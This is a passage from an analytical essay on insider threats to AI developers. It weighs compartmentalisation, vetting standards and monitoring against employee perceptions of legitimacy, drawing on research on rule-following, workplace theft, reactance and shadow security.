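Experts also disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielding against stray signals. Those from the intelligence community mostly thought these measures essential for defending against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity to be worse for insights than for weights. A developer can move weights to a guarded server without changing much else in the office. But insights exist in conversations, documents and people's memories, so the developer has to restrict ordinary work to protect them.

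Knowledge in people's heads is hard to control because they need it to do their work. A researcher has to understand a training method to improve it, and she keeps that understanding when she goes home or changes jobs. She may not realise that a trick is her employer's secret, since much of what she knows is common knowledge in the field. Software that blocks her from emailing a file cannot stop her from revealing the trick when she answers a question at a conference dinner.

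Some of the most valuable insights are also among the easiest to pass on. The study's example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An overheard phone call could be enough to leak it. Another example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. A competitor that had learned this technique before its publication would not have gained a model to run, but it could have improved every language model it trained afterwards.

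Technical controls protect some insights better than others. A complete training system may need tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody can memorise, so the controls that protect weights would also protect much of it. A thief also needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to use what he has learned. Insights also lose value over time. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, and some innovations give their owner an advantage for only a few weeks. In those cases, a developer may only have to delay a leak.

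Compartmentalisation can reduce how much a researcher learns and how many others know the same thing, but it cannot remove what she already knows. At the third level, a developer keeps lists of who belongs to each compartment, and its systems check those lists before opening a file. At the fourth, encryption and the operating system prevent even privileged users in one compartment from accessing another.

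Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalisation the main structural defence against a planted agent, who would get the contents of only one compartment. They add that such agents would still be hard to detect. Compartmentalisation is an important exception to the first premise, because it limits what the agent can take and requires nothing of him.

Boundaries between compartments can hinder research, and information can still cross them. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which is hard if nobody may work in two of them. Internal AI tools can also leak information between compartments. For example, a coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may suggest one team's secret method to a programmer on another team who isn't allowed to see it. People from different compartments can also reveal restricted information by talking about their work over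 lunch.

The premise therefore holds for compact insights among the people who have to know them. Compartmentalisation reduces the number of those people, but the rest of the protection depends on their discretion.

### Dangerous facts

The limit on outgoing data is useless for a dangerous fact, which may fit into one sentence and takes no computing power to understand. A developer can still limit how many people know it, but may have good reason to share it more widely. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company shares its unredacted reports on catastrophic risk with at least 200 employees. One benefit Anthropic mentions is that these employees can raise concerns if they think the published version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. Sharing the reports with only 20 employees would make a leak less likely but weaken this check on the company.

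Dangerous facts fit the first premise best of the three things a developer protects. Once an employee knows one, technical controls can do almost nothing to stop them from telling a journalist, a friend or a foreign agent.

### Which insiders the published standards cover

Anthropic has said in some detail which of its own staff its security is meant to stop. It first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the standard was meant to make the model harder to misuse and its weights harder to steal. The company expected the security part of the standard to require about 5–10% of its employees to do security or closely related work.

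The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force listed the attackers that ASL-3 had to withstand, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and "internal employees". A footnote limited the employee threat to "basic insider risk", meaning risk from people with neither permanent nor temporary access to the systems that process weights. It excluded sophisticated insiders, who have such access or can request it, and insiders whom a state has compromised. According to Anthropic's list of changes, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until 14 May 2025. After the revision, the exclusion covered employees with access who act alone, out of greed or anger, as well as those working for a state.

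The standard therefore covered the employees whom technical controls can most easily keep away from the weights and left out the people whose own conduct matters most. Anthropic excluded the most capable outside attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. That argument is reasonable for a state that already has weapons laboratories, but it does not apply to an employee acting alone, who could sell the weights to one of the criminal or terrorist groups that the standard was supposed to keep out.

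In its policy in force since July 2026, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3. It also recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which developers whose AI can automate or greatly accelerate AI research should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest access could not use that AI to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting this standard unilaterally, because a developer that paused to put safeguards in place might be overtaken by less careful ones.

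By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by employees and AI systems. It describes this as a public goal, not a firm commitment. Such records work mainly through deterrence, though they can also prevent harm if the company cuts off someone's access in time.

The SL5 draft has stricter requirements for staff than either version of Anthropic's policy. It assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights, and each level adds obligations to those of the level below.

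| Sensitivity level | Obligations in the access agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| 3 | Reporting of foreign contacts, restrictions on second jobs |
| 4 | Acknowledgement of two-person approval, notice of travel |
| 5 | Special procedures for custodians, restrictions after leaving the company |

Everyone fills in a long background questionnaire modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At the two highest levels, the company also interviews the employee and people who know them. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at level five may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and they may not be there alone.

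Staff can choose whether to meet many of these obligations. A custodian who meets a charming stranger on holiday has to decide whether to report it, and a private company will seldom find out if she doesn't. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is inherently limited, and they leave open whether a developer could reach SL5 without the government's help. So even a design that physically limits data and locks it inside chips relies on honest answers from the people who run it.

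### How much attitudes and access could each change

The following calculation compares these protections using invented numbers. Suppose N people know a secret small enough to pass on in conversation, and each has a chance p of seriously disclosing it within a year. If they act independently, the chance that all of them keep it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one serious disclosure is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

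| Illustrative case | People who know (N) | Yearly chance for each (p) | Chance of at least one disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| Better attitudes halve p | 1,000 | 0.05% | 39% |
| Compartmentalisation cuts N | 50 | 0.1% | 5% |
| Starting point plus one recruited agent | 1,000 plus agent | 0.1%; agent 50% | 82% |
| The same, with everyone else's p halved | 1,000 plus agent | 0.05%; agent 50% | 70% |

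Halving p across a whole workforce would be a remarkable achievement for any programme to improve legitimacy, and in this example it prevents many disclosures. Cutting N from 1,000 to 50 prevents far more. To get the same result with 1,000 people, the company would have to reduce p twentyfold. If compartmentalisation annoyed the 50 who still knew the secret, their p would have to rise about twentyfold to cancel the benefit.

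However, the 5% is the chance that one particular secret gets out. If the developer divides its 1,000 people into 20 compartments of 50, each with its own secret, the chance that at least one of the 20 secrets gets out is still 63%, but each leak exposes one secret instead of all of them.

Better attitudes don't directly reduce the risk from a recruited agent, whose chance of disclosing the secret is 50% whatever he thinks of the company's procedures. Halving everyone else's chance of disclosing it therefore lowers the total chance of a leak only from 82% to 70%. Compartmentalisation keeps the total at 5% if the agent is outside the group of 50. If he gets into the group, as a competent intelligence service will try to ensure, the total rises to about 52%.

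Legitimacy may still affect the agent through his colleagues' willingness to report him. If five of them notice a warning sign, such as repeated requests for files unrelated to his work, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 23%. If each has a 20% chance, it is 67%. Anthropic's 2024 plans included a programme to encourage staff to report such risks, but they contain no figures for how often anyone does.

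Suppose also that every report reaches someone who stops the agent in time, which is a generous assumption. The agent's chance of success then falls from 50% to 39% if his colleagues are reluctant to report, and to 16% if they are willing. With 1,000 other people at the original p, the chance of at least one disclosure is 77% with reluctant colleagues and 69% with willing ones. If the same improvement in attitudes also halves everyone else's p, the chance drops to 49%. Changing attitudes therefore achieves considerably more if it affects reporting as well as disclosure, but the fourfold rise in reporting is an assumption, and it remains to be shown that legitimacy could produce it.

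More reporting also means more false alarms. If 20 innocent employees show the same warning sign during the year, five colleagues notice each of them, and each colleague has a 20% chance of reporting it, about 13 of the 20 would come under suspicion. A security team that handled those cases badly could lose the goodwill that produced the reports.

All these figures assume that people act independently, but often they don't. One unpopular decision, such as a round of dismissals, may make many employees more likely to leak at once. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody would disclose anything, while in the tenth each of the 1,000 employees has a 1% chance of doing so. The average p is still 0.1% a year, but the chance of at least one disclosure in a random year is now about 10%, not 63%. In the bad year, the company should expect about ten disclosures. Halving p that year would hardly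 help, because the chance of at least one disclosure would still be 99%. Avoiding the decision that angered employees, or explaining it better, would help much more.

Colleagues who might report a warning sign also influence one another. Each may assume that somebody else has already reported it, or they may all have heard that the security team ignores reports. If five colleagues each have a 20% chance of reporting and decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 67%. That chance falls to 20% if they all report or all keep quiet together. A team can raise it above 67% by agreeing in advance who will report.

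## Does legitimacy or fear of punishment predict rule-following?

The second premise is that belief in a rule's legitimacy accounts for more protective behaviour than fear of punishment does. Researchers have compared the two motives in workplaces for more than twenty years. Nearly all of them asked employees about their beliefs and how well they follow the rules, then checked which beliefs were associated with better compliance. Only a few counted thefts, or treated some people better than others and observed the results.

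### Bank staff and a national sample

Blader and Tyler published two surveys on this question in 2005. In their article for NYU Stern, they call the use of rewards and punishments "command-and-control" and measure it by how likely employees think their supervisor is to notice what they do, and how much the consequences would matter to them. The alternative, which they call self-regulation, consists of the beliefs that the organisation's authorities are legitimate and that its values match the employee's own. They tested which approach better predicted compliance (following rules in general), deference (following them even when no one will know) and deliberate rule-breaking.

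Among the 540 bank employees, self-regulation predicted compliance, deference and rule-breaking better than command-and-control did. The other survey covered 4,430 employees across the United States and 831 supervisors, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Rule Adherence*. Self-regulation again better predicted deference and rule-breaking, and legitimacy seemed to matter somewhat more than shared values. But command-and-control had more influence on compliance than self-regulation did, and employees who expected their supervisor to notice their conduct scored better on all three measures.

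The result for deference is the most relevant to a developer, because so many protective acts happen out of its sight. It is also the least surprising, because fear of punishment gives employees little reason to follow a rule when nobody will know whether they did, so the comparison favours legitimacy from the start. Oddly, the expectation of being noticed still predicted deference, possibly because the question about how much attention a supervisor pays to the rules measures good management as well as fear.

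If self-regulation predicts rule-following better than fear of punishment does, that is only partial evidence for legitimacy, because the comparison also counts agreement with the company's values as self-regulation.

Tyler and colleagues report that the supervisors' ratings supported the same argument as the employees' own accounts, so self-flattery is less likely to explain the whole pattern.

### Police officers and soldiers

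Of these groups, the 209 law enforcement officers and 210 soldiers whom Tyler and colleagues surveyed are the most similar to AI staff trusted with dangerous tools. The officers and soldiers carry weapons, work under strict rules and often make decisions with no superior present.

Among the soldiers, legitimacy predicted all three kinds of conduct studied: doing the job as specified, complying with rules and voluntarily deferring to policies. Among the law enforcement officers, it predicted compliance and deference. Rewards and sanctions had a clear effect in some analyses, but usually a smaller one than legitimacy or shared values. A single model combining all these factors, in which fair treatment shaped values and values shaped conduct, explained 54% of the variation in rule-following among soldiers but only 17% among officers (23% for city police and 13% for federal agents).

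Tyler and colleagues suggest that the model works best where people most often have to restrain their own use of violence, though they acknowledge that the groups differ in many other ways. Federal agents do more specialised work and have to restrain themselves in this way least often, and the model explained their conduct worst. They probably resemble AI researchers more than infantry soldiers do.

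The study also measured fear of punishment poorly. Its four questions about rewards and sanctions covered how much good or bad work affects pay, how much it would hurt to be caught breaking a rule, and how much the supervisor would care. None covered how likely respondents thought they were to be caught, although in the national survey that expectation had mattered more than the consequences.

The soldiers' answers to those four questions about sanctions were also not very consistent with one another, with a reliability of 0.66, compared with 0.94 for the twelve questions about legitimacy. Random error in a measure shrinks its correlation with anything else by a factor equal to the square root of its reliability. The soldiers' answers about sanctions would therefore show about 81% of their true correlation with rule-following, and their answers about legitimacy about 97%. Correcting for this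 would narrow the gap between the two motives but might not close it.

*On the Importance of a Procedurally Fair Organizational Climate*, by Brimbal, Bradford and colleagues, reports similar results from a newer survey of 711 American investigators who had attended federal training courses. Those who saw their organisation as legitimate reported more compliance and more willingness to do work beyond their formal duties. Only 11% of the people invited took part, and people who answer a voluntary half-hour survey may be unusually willing to go beyond their duties.

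Tyler argues against deterrence by estimating how little of people's behaviour it explains. He attributes about 10% of the variation in employees' behaviour to incentives at work, and cites a review by Robert MacCoun in which deterrence explained about 5% of the variation in drug use. These figures measure how much deterrence accounts for differences between people, not how much harm it prevents. Suppose everyone at a developer believes that stealing model weights would lead to prison, and this belief stops 20 people who would otherwise have tried. Because everyone holds the belief, it explains none of the differences between employees, even though it prevented 20 attempts. A survey would also miss the effect of a belief in legitimacy that everyone shared.

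### Studies of information security policies

Employees may think about password rules differently from rules on working hours, so studies of security policies are a closer test. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior* lists 53 studies of deterrence and employee misconduct from 2000 to 2022, mostly about security or personal use of the internet at work. Of the 53 studies, 49 used only self-reported data.

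Son (2011) tested whether Blader and Tyler's ideas hold for security policies. Son surveyed employees about the certainty and severity of punishment, the legitimacy of the policy and how well their own values matched the organisation's. When the analysis included legitimacy and shared values, neither certainty nor severity had a statistically significant effect on compliance. Li and colleagues (2014) likewise found that self-regulation did more than sanctions to promote compliance with rules on internet use, and that the effect of sanctions came mainly from their certainty.

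These results are less decisive than they appear, because consistent enforcement may help make a policy seem legitimate. Staff who watch a favoured colleague escape punishment are likely to think less of the rule. If so, sanctions affect rule-following partly by making the policy seem legitimate, and an analysis that holds legitimacy constant will miss that part of their effect.

Later studies have not always agreed with Son. *Peers matter* (Yazdanmehra, Wang and Yang, 2020) describes a 2018 study by Alzahrani and colleagues in which neither legitimacy nor shared values had a significant relationship with compliance, and it lists contradictory results for sanctions too. The paper's own survey suggests one reason for the disagreement. Sanctions and legitimacy both had weaker effects where staff saw strict rule-following as the norm, and among employees who took their cues from colleagues.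 In a close-knit research team, what colleagues do may matter more than legitimacy or fear of punishment.

Meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, should help settle such conflicts. *Seeing the forest and the trees* (Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, 2017) pooled 25 studies and sorted the possible influences on compliance into 17 categories. The table gives nine of these categories with their standardised effect sizes, where 0 means no relationship.

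| Influence on compliance | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Attitude to complying | 0.57 |
| Personal norms and ethics | 0.54 |
| What others expect | 0.54 |
| Commitment of top management | 0.47 |
| Certainty of detection | 0.41 |
| Support from the organisation | 0.33 |
| Expectation of punishment | 0.33 |
| Severity of punishment | 0.11 |
| Rewards | 0.05 |

Legitimacy is not among the 17 categories, so this ranking cannot show whether it predicts rule-following better than deterrence does. The top categories concern agreement with the policy and pressure from other people. Cram and colleagues say these are also the hardest for managers to change. The table does show that "fear of punishment" is too broad a term, because the chance of being caught had nearly four times the effect of the severity of the punishment. Its effect was close to that of top management's commitment.

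It is uncertain whether severity has only a weak effect. Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot, in *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2019), repeated the analysis with 95 papers, this time including research on breaking policies as well as complying with them. According to the summary of prior studies, the effects of detection and severity were both between 0.30 and 0.50. The larger analysis therefore supports deterrence more strongly than the smaller one did.

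Most of this research also asks what people intend to do rather than what they do. Of the 25 studies in the 2017 analysis, 21 asked whether people intended to comply and only five asked whether they did (one asked both). The two questions can produce very different results. Rewards were associated with slightly better compliance in studies that asked about actual behaviour (0.19), but with worse compliance in studies that asked about intentions (−0.27). Results also varied with how specific the policy was. Other people's expectations had an effect of 0.63 on compliance with security policy in general, but only 0.20 on compliance with a specific policy, such as one on backups or antivirus software. An AI developer wants people to follow specific rules, where the effects seem to be smaller.

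Employees also differ in how they respond to punishment, which averages don't show. Li and colleagues (2010) found that severe sanctions encouraged compliance only among employees who saw little wrong with misusing the internet at work. Among those with moderate or strong objections, they reduced the intention to comply. Jaeger and colleagues (2021) separated employees who liked their security policy from those who disliked it but complied anyway. The first group was motivated by personal norms, while the second responded to punishment, mostly its severity. Liu and colleagues (2022) found that expecting punishment had a stronger effect on employees who felt little commitment to their organisation.

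If these findings are right, the stronger motive differs between employees. Most may follow security rules because they accept them, while a minority follows them because they fear punishment. The second premise would then be true on average, but fear of punishment would still be the stronger motive for the people a developer has most reason to worry about.

Only one study on the list tracked how long the effect of punishment lasted. Hensel and Kacprzak (2021) used an organisation's records of the time staff wasted online before and after it punished some offenders. Both the punished staff and their colleagues changed their behaviour, and the change lasted for the three months until the data ended. The study had no comparison group, so something else might have caused the change. Still, it measured actual behaviour in a real workplace, and it suggests that staff respond when they see a rule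 enforced.

### Greenberg's pay-cut experiment

The best-known evidence that goes beyond questionnaires comes from *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990), which studied three factories in the American Midwest. All three belonged to one company and made small mechanical parts. After the company lost two large contracts, it cut everyone's pay at plants A and B by 15% for ten weeks to avoid layoffs. Plant C did not depend on the contracts and kept its normal pay.

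The company let Greenberg vary how it announced the cut, with the two announcements assigned to the plants at random. At Plant A, the company's president held a meeting of about 90 minutes. He said that the cut would apply to everyone, including him, and would prevent layoffs. He showed cash-flow charts, apologised repeatedly and spent about an hour answering questions. At Plant B, a vice president spoke for about 15 minutes. He mentioned the lost contracts, did not apologise and said he would take one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane.

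Greenberg measured theft by shrinkage, the percentage of tools, supplies and other stock that had disappeared without a known reason such as sales, waste or normal use. Staff from headquarters, who didn't know what the experiment was about, counted the stock every week outside working hours. Employees also filled in an anonymous questionnaire about their pay every two weeks.

| During the ten-week pay cut | Plant A: full explanation | Plant B: brief explanation | Plant C: no cut |
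|---|---|---|---|
| Stock missing without explanation | 5.7% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Fairness of pay (score from 20 to 90) | 59.6 | 40.2 | 61.0 |
| Resignations | 1 | 12 | 0 |

Theft rates at the three plants did not differ significantly before the pay cut or after normal pay returned. During the cut, theft was 5.2 percentage points higher at Plant B than at Plant C, but only 2 points higher at Plant A than at Plant C. On those figures, the better explanation at Plant A prevented about 60% of the extra theft. Some extra theft remained even though workers there rated their pay almost as fair as before.

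The experiment has a serious weakness because it compared three plants rather than three large groups of people assigned at random. Weekly counts over ten weeks give many measurements, but they all come from the same three places. If people at Plant B were more tolerant of theft, or if its workers doubted that the cut would end after ten weeks, the result might look the same. Greenberg acknowledges this and adds that he could not rule out a seasonal rise in theft. In his favour, the plants' workers were similar in age, education and length of service, and theft returned to normal when pay did.

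It is also impossible to tell which difference between the two announcements mattered, because Plant A got more information, more sympathy, more time for questions and a more senior speaker. A developer that copied only the charts might get little benefit.

The experiment has two further limits as evidence for the second premise. Greenberg asked workers whether their pay was fair, but not whether they thought the company had the right to cut it. Workers at Plant A may have stolen less because they were less angry, regardless of their view of the company's authority. He also did not vary the chance or severity of punishment, so his results cannot show whether a good explanation reduces theft more than stricter searches would. They do show that honest, considerate treatment probably reduces theft among people with a new grievance.

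Other research on theft and cheating gives some support. *Correlates of Employee Theft* surveyed staff at 18 fast-food restaurants with a theft problem. The fairness of procedures and whether employees regarded theft as deviant both helped to explain how much theft they saw around them. The fairness of outcomes, treatment by managers and job satisfaction did not. Greenberg followed up with a laboratory experiment in 1993. Students who got a curt explanation of their pay took money they were not due more often than students who got a full one, according to 1cademy's *Greenberg's (1993) Study on Procedural Justice and Employee Theft*.

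Resentment can be a stronger motive for cheating than money. CBIA's *Employees Might Cheat More for Less* describes an experiment in which people reported their own number of correct answers and received either 5 or 25 cents for each. When everyone knew both rates, those paid 5 cents cheated more often than those paid 25 cents, the opposite of what a simple calculation of gains and risks would predict.

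### Correlation, cause and the policing trials

Apart from these experiments, most of the evidence comes from single surveys, and a correlation in a survey has several possible causes. Legitimacy may make people follow rules. But people who already break rules may decide that the rules are illegitimate to excuse themselves. Conscientious people may respect authority and also follow rules, without either causing the other. Someone in a good mood may answer every question favourably. Tyler and colleagues advise caution about inferring causes, because they questioned each officer and soldier only once.

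The fullest argument on this point is about policing. In *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep accepted that people who think the police treat them fairly also tend to see the police as legitimate and obey the law, but argued that nobody had yet shown that a policy of fairer treatment would change people's views of the police or their behaviour. A person's upbringing, neighbourhood or past dealings with the police could explain the whole correlation.

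Tyler replied in the same journal with *Procedural Justice and Policing: A Rush to Judgment?* (2017). He argues that surveys, studies that question the same people more than once, and experiments have different weaknesses but agree with one another, and that together they give enough support to act on. This is a fair way to reason about a belief that researchers can't easily assign at random. It is less persuasive for research on security policies, where most studies share the same weakness.

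Randomised trials avoid the problem because chance decides who gets the fairer treatment. Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues, including Tyler, ran one in Queensland and reported it in *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy* (2013). At randomly chosen roadside breath tests, officers followed a script that explained the purpose of the test and invited drivers to speak. Those drivers rated the police better than drivers who had an ordinary test. The trial measured opinions by questionnaire and did not track whether anyone later drove drunk. Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tried a similar approach in Scotland in the winter of 2013–14, but it did not improve trust in the police or their perceived legitimacy.

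*Reforming the Police Through Procedural Justice Training* (2022), by David Weisburd and colleagues, including Telep, one of the two critics, measured much more. The researchers randomly assigned 120 high-crime places in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, to officers with or without five days of training in fair procedure. Observers watched the officers at work, and the researchers counted arrests and crimes and surveyed residents before and after.

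The trained officers treated people more fairly and made far fewer arrests. Recorded crime fell by 14% relative to the other places, and residents were less likely to think that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force. Fairer treatment therefore seems to have changed behaviour, which answers part of Nagin and Telep's objection. But residents' views of police fairness and legitimacy did not differ significantly between the two groups of places, so the trial does not confirm that legitimacy was the cause.

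Residents are not employees of the police, however. The trial closest to a workplace is in *Can You Build a Better Cop?* (2018), in which Emily Owens and colleagues tested the effect of how supervisors in Seattle treat their own officers. Supervisors held a respectful, non-disciplinary conversation with randomly selected officers about a recent encounter with the public. Those officers were later less likely to make arrests or use force than similar officers who had no such conversation. This is good evidence that considerate treatment by a superior can change what employees do when the superior is absent, but not that it makes them more likely to follow rules, since most arrests are within the rules.

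Nobody seems to have run an experiment that properly tests the second premise. It would give some teams a well-explained security rule, others a rule with a higher chance of detection, and others a rule with both, then measure what they did. A large AI developer could run this trial on ordinary rules, such as those on sharing access or labelling documents, without putting model weights at risk.

### Minor rule-breaking and serious theft

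The employees in these surveys reported on everyday conduct, such as whether they follow their supervisor's instructions. Surveys of ordinary staff provide almost no evidence about theft of model weights, which would be rare and extreme. If one employee in 1,000 would commit such a theft, a sample the size of Blader and Tyler's bank survey has a 58% chance of including no such employee. If it did include one, that person would be unlikely to admit it on a form, and their answers would barely affect the average.

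The factory thefts are a closer comparison, but they too were probably small. Greenberg had only plant-wide totals and could not trace thefts to individuals, so many workers taking a few supplies each would produce the same percentage as one worker taking a great deal. Theft at Plant B during the pay cut was about 2.4 times the rate at Plant C. If bad treatment had the same effect on serious disclosure, a yearly chance of 0.1% per person would rise to 0.24%, and the chance of at least one disclosure among 1,000 people would rise from 63% to 91%. A badly explained decision would then be very dangerous. But a person who pockets a tool after a pay cut can tell himself that the company owes him something, and handing the company's most valuable asset to a competitor or a foreign state takes a different sort of reasoning.

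The research may understate the effect of fear of punishment for the same reason. Li and colleagues (2021) found that sanctions had a negligible effect on personal use of the internet at work, probably because employees don't expect serious punishment for something so common. They would expect it for stealing weights, which could end a career and lead to prison. Pooled results across the field also suggest that sanctions predict malicious violations better than other violations. But Lowry and colleagues (2015) found that the certainty, severity and speed of punishment did not significantly affect computer abuse in reaction to stricter security policies. Employees who are angry enough may stop weighing the consequences.

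A developer can reasonably apply this research only to its ordinary staff and ordinary rules. People who regard a rule as legitimate probably do follow it more often when nobody is watching, which matters for rules about conversations outside the office and lending access to colleagues. Where conduct is visible, a credible chance of being noticed seems to work about as well, and increasing that chance is probably more useful than threatening harsher penalties. When the company has to impose something unwelcome, a full and honest explanation takes little effort and may prevent some retaliation.

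The research gives no such guidance about a recruited agent, because none of these studies identified anyone who had joined an organisation to betray it. The studies also didn't measure whether employees report a colleague's suspicious behaviour. Brimbal and colleagues came closest by asking about doing more than the job requires, but volunteering for overtime is very different from reporting a friend to the security team.

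## How monitoring and burdensome rules change staff behaviour

Most surveys of rule-following treat legitimacy and fear of punishment as separate motives and compare their strength, but in a real workplace each can change the other. A new monitoring system makes a developer more likely to catch a thief, but it may also make honest staff less willing to follow rules that no system can check. If the second effect is large enough, more enforcement makes the developer less secure. The weak form of the claim about legitimacy, that enforcement fails without it, depends largely on how often this happens.

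Researchers have described three ways that monitoring and burdensome rules could change staff behaviour. People may resist a loss of freedom, feel less responsible for conduct that someone else is watching, or run out of patience with effort that seems pointless. A good explanation of the rules may prevent the resistance, but it does little to help someone whose access request takes a week.

### Reactance

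Reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm described in 1966, is the urge to restore a threatened freedom. It arises when a rule or monitoring system restricts, or seems about to restrict, something people regard as theirs to decide, such as what to read online at lunch. They then want that freedom more and resent whoever threatened it. They may break the new rule, or retaliate by ignoring a different one where nobody is looking.

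Perceived legitimacy should keep this process from starting. An employee who thinks the company was always entitled to decide how people use its laptops loses no freedom when it sets rules for them. The same employee may react strongly if the company wants to inspect a personal phone.

For *When computer monitoring backfires* (2011), Posey, Bennett and colleagues surveyed 439 people who worked in banking, finance and insurance. More monitoring was associated with more computer abuse inside the organisation, but not with more antisocial behaviour. Employees who felt that monitoring invaded their privacy tended to think their employer's procedures were unfair, and those who thought the procedures were unfair tended to think the outcomes were unfair too. Both beliefs predicted computer abuse, but only the belief that outcomes were unfair predicted antisocial behaviour.

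A survey like this cannot show that the monitoring came before the abuse. A bank that has caught staff misusing customer records has good reason to watch them more closely, and that alone would produce a link between monitoring and abuse. The chain from privacy to unfairness to abuse is more informative because it shows where an employer might intervene.

Lowry, Posey and colleagues (2015), in *Leveraging fairness and reactance theories to deter reactive computer abuse*, studied how employees respond when their employer tightens security policies. They combined reactance with fairness theory, which concerns how people assign blame. On their account, employees blame the company for a new restriction, and may retaliate, if they think it could and should have acted differently. An adequate explanation can change that judgement, for instance by showing that every alternative was worse. Employees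 who thought they had received an adequate explanation felt less restricted and trusted the organisation more, and those with more trust reported less abuse. Greenberg's factory experiment supports the same conclusion and is better evidence, because he counted missing stock instead of asking people what they had done.

### Displaced responsibility

Monitoring may also weaken people's own restraint without making them angry. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel and colleagues, *Harvard Business Review*, 2022) attributes this to a reduced sense of agency, the feeling that one's actions are one's own. When an employer visibly takes charge of detecting misconduct, employees start to feel that whoever is watching is responsible for their behaviour. Their own standards then restrain them less, and they take opportunities for misconduct that they would otherwise have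 passed up. Thiel and colleagues think people are mostly unaware of the change.

Thiel and colleagues surveyed more than 100 American employees, some of whom were monitored at work. The monitored employees were substantially more likely to break rules, for example by stealing equipment or deliberately working slowly. The researchers then ran an experiment with 200 people, telling half that they would be under electronic surveillance and giving everyone a chance to cheat. Those who expected surveillance cheated more. Fair treatment seemed to reduce the effect by protecting employees' sense of agency.

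The experiment rules out the explanation that employers monitor workforces that already misbehave. But its stakes were low, since nobody risked prison for cheating on a short task. A severe penalty might outweigh any drop in how responsible people feel for their actions. The research also groups very different acts together. Thiel told Brink News that the "deviance" he studies ranges from sabotage and theft to arriving late.

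At an AI developer, displaced responsibility could lead staff to break rules without meaning to. For example, a researcher might find that she can open another team's folder and assume that she is allowed to, because the system would otherwise have blocked her. She feels no resentment and doesn't realise that she has broken a rule. The better a company's controls usually are, the more natural her assumption becomes, and the more harm she can do when someone sets the permissions wrongly.

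### The compliance budget

Most people will put up with some inconvenience for security, but only so much. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, drew this idea from 17 interviews in two companies. They suggest that managers should treat employees' willingness to comply as a limited budget, since using it on one rule leaves less for the others.

Employees weigh how burdensome a rule seems against how much it seems to achieve. According to *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides that summarises the theory, the perceived burden matters more than the measurable one, and it accumulates across all of a person's security tasks. Once the total passes the person's limit, they begin to skip tasks, though not necessarily the ones that burdened them most.

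Suppose a researcher will tolerate 30 minutes of security work a day. She spends 15 minutes requesting access, 10 labelling documents, and five checking who can see her messages before she posts them. The company then adds a second approval, which takes another 10 minutes. She can't open the files without both approvals, so she spends less time on labelling and checking messages. A security team that measured only the approvals would see full compliance. The new control may protect the weights a little better but make the company's algorithmic insights easier to leak.

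Perceived legitimacy might raise her limit, and an explanation might make the second approval seem less pointless. But she could fully accept the security team's authority and still run out of time. In that case, the company would help most by making the approvals faster.

### Shadow security

Employees who find an official rule unworkable often invent a substitute. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) calls these private arrangements "shadow security". It analyses interviews of about 50 minutes each with 118 employees of a large multinational company in the US and Britain. The interviewers asked only about employees' experience of the company's security policies and did not press anyone to admit breaking rules.

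| What employees reported | Number out of 118 |
|---|---|
| Knew that the information they handled was important | 118 |
| Took active steps to protect it | 108 |
| Security measures had blocked their main task | 53 |
| Following the rules had slowed their work | 47 |
| Used unapproved methods when security disrupted their work | 43 |
| Devised their own solutions because IT support was slow | 38 |
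| Wrote down passwords they rarely used | 37 |
| Used colleagues' accounts | 13 |

The participants had answered a company newsletter, so they may have cared about security more than most of their colleagues. But the figures count only people who happened to mention each practice, so the true numbers could be higher.

One participant described a man who waited about four months for access to the systems he needed and got it only when he was about to leave. Until then, he used other people's logins. Lending him a login broke the rules, but his colleagues had little reason to think they were harming the company. Managers often knew about this kind of sharing and supported it. In many teams they also decided who could see what, although the three managers in the study said they had received no security training.

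These employees agreed with the purpose of the rules and broke them anyway, so a survey of attitudes would have made the company look safer than it was. Kirlappos and colleagues conclude that a security team should study the workarounds to find out which rules need changing, but they warn against trusting the workarounds. One employee, for example, moved files on an unencrypted memory stick and believed that deleting them afterwards made this nearly safe.

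Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013) reached the same conclusion in a larger study, *Comply or die is dead*. They interviewed 126 employees and surveyed 1,256, and found that employees broke security rules mainly because they thought the rules conflicted with productive work.

Ignoring staff who report such conflicts makes things worse. Eight of the 118 participants felt the company had ignored concerns they raised. One had reported that a contractor received a laptop that still held a director's files. Employees whose reports go unanswered will probably make fewer of them, and an AI developer needs those reports to catch a planted agent.

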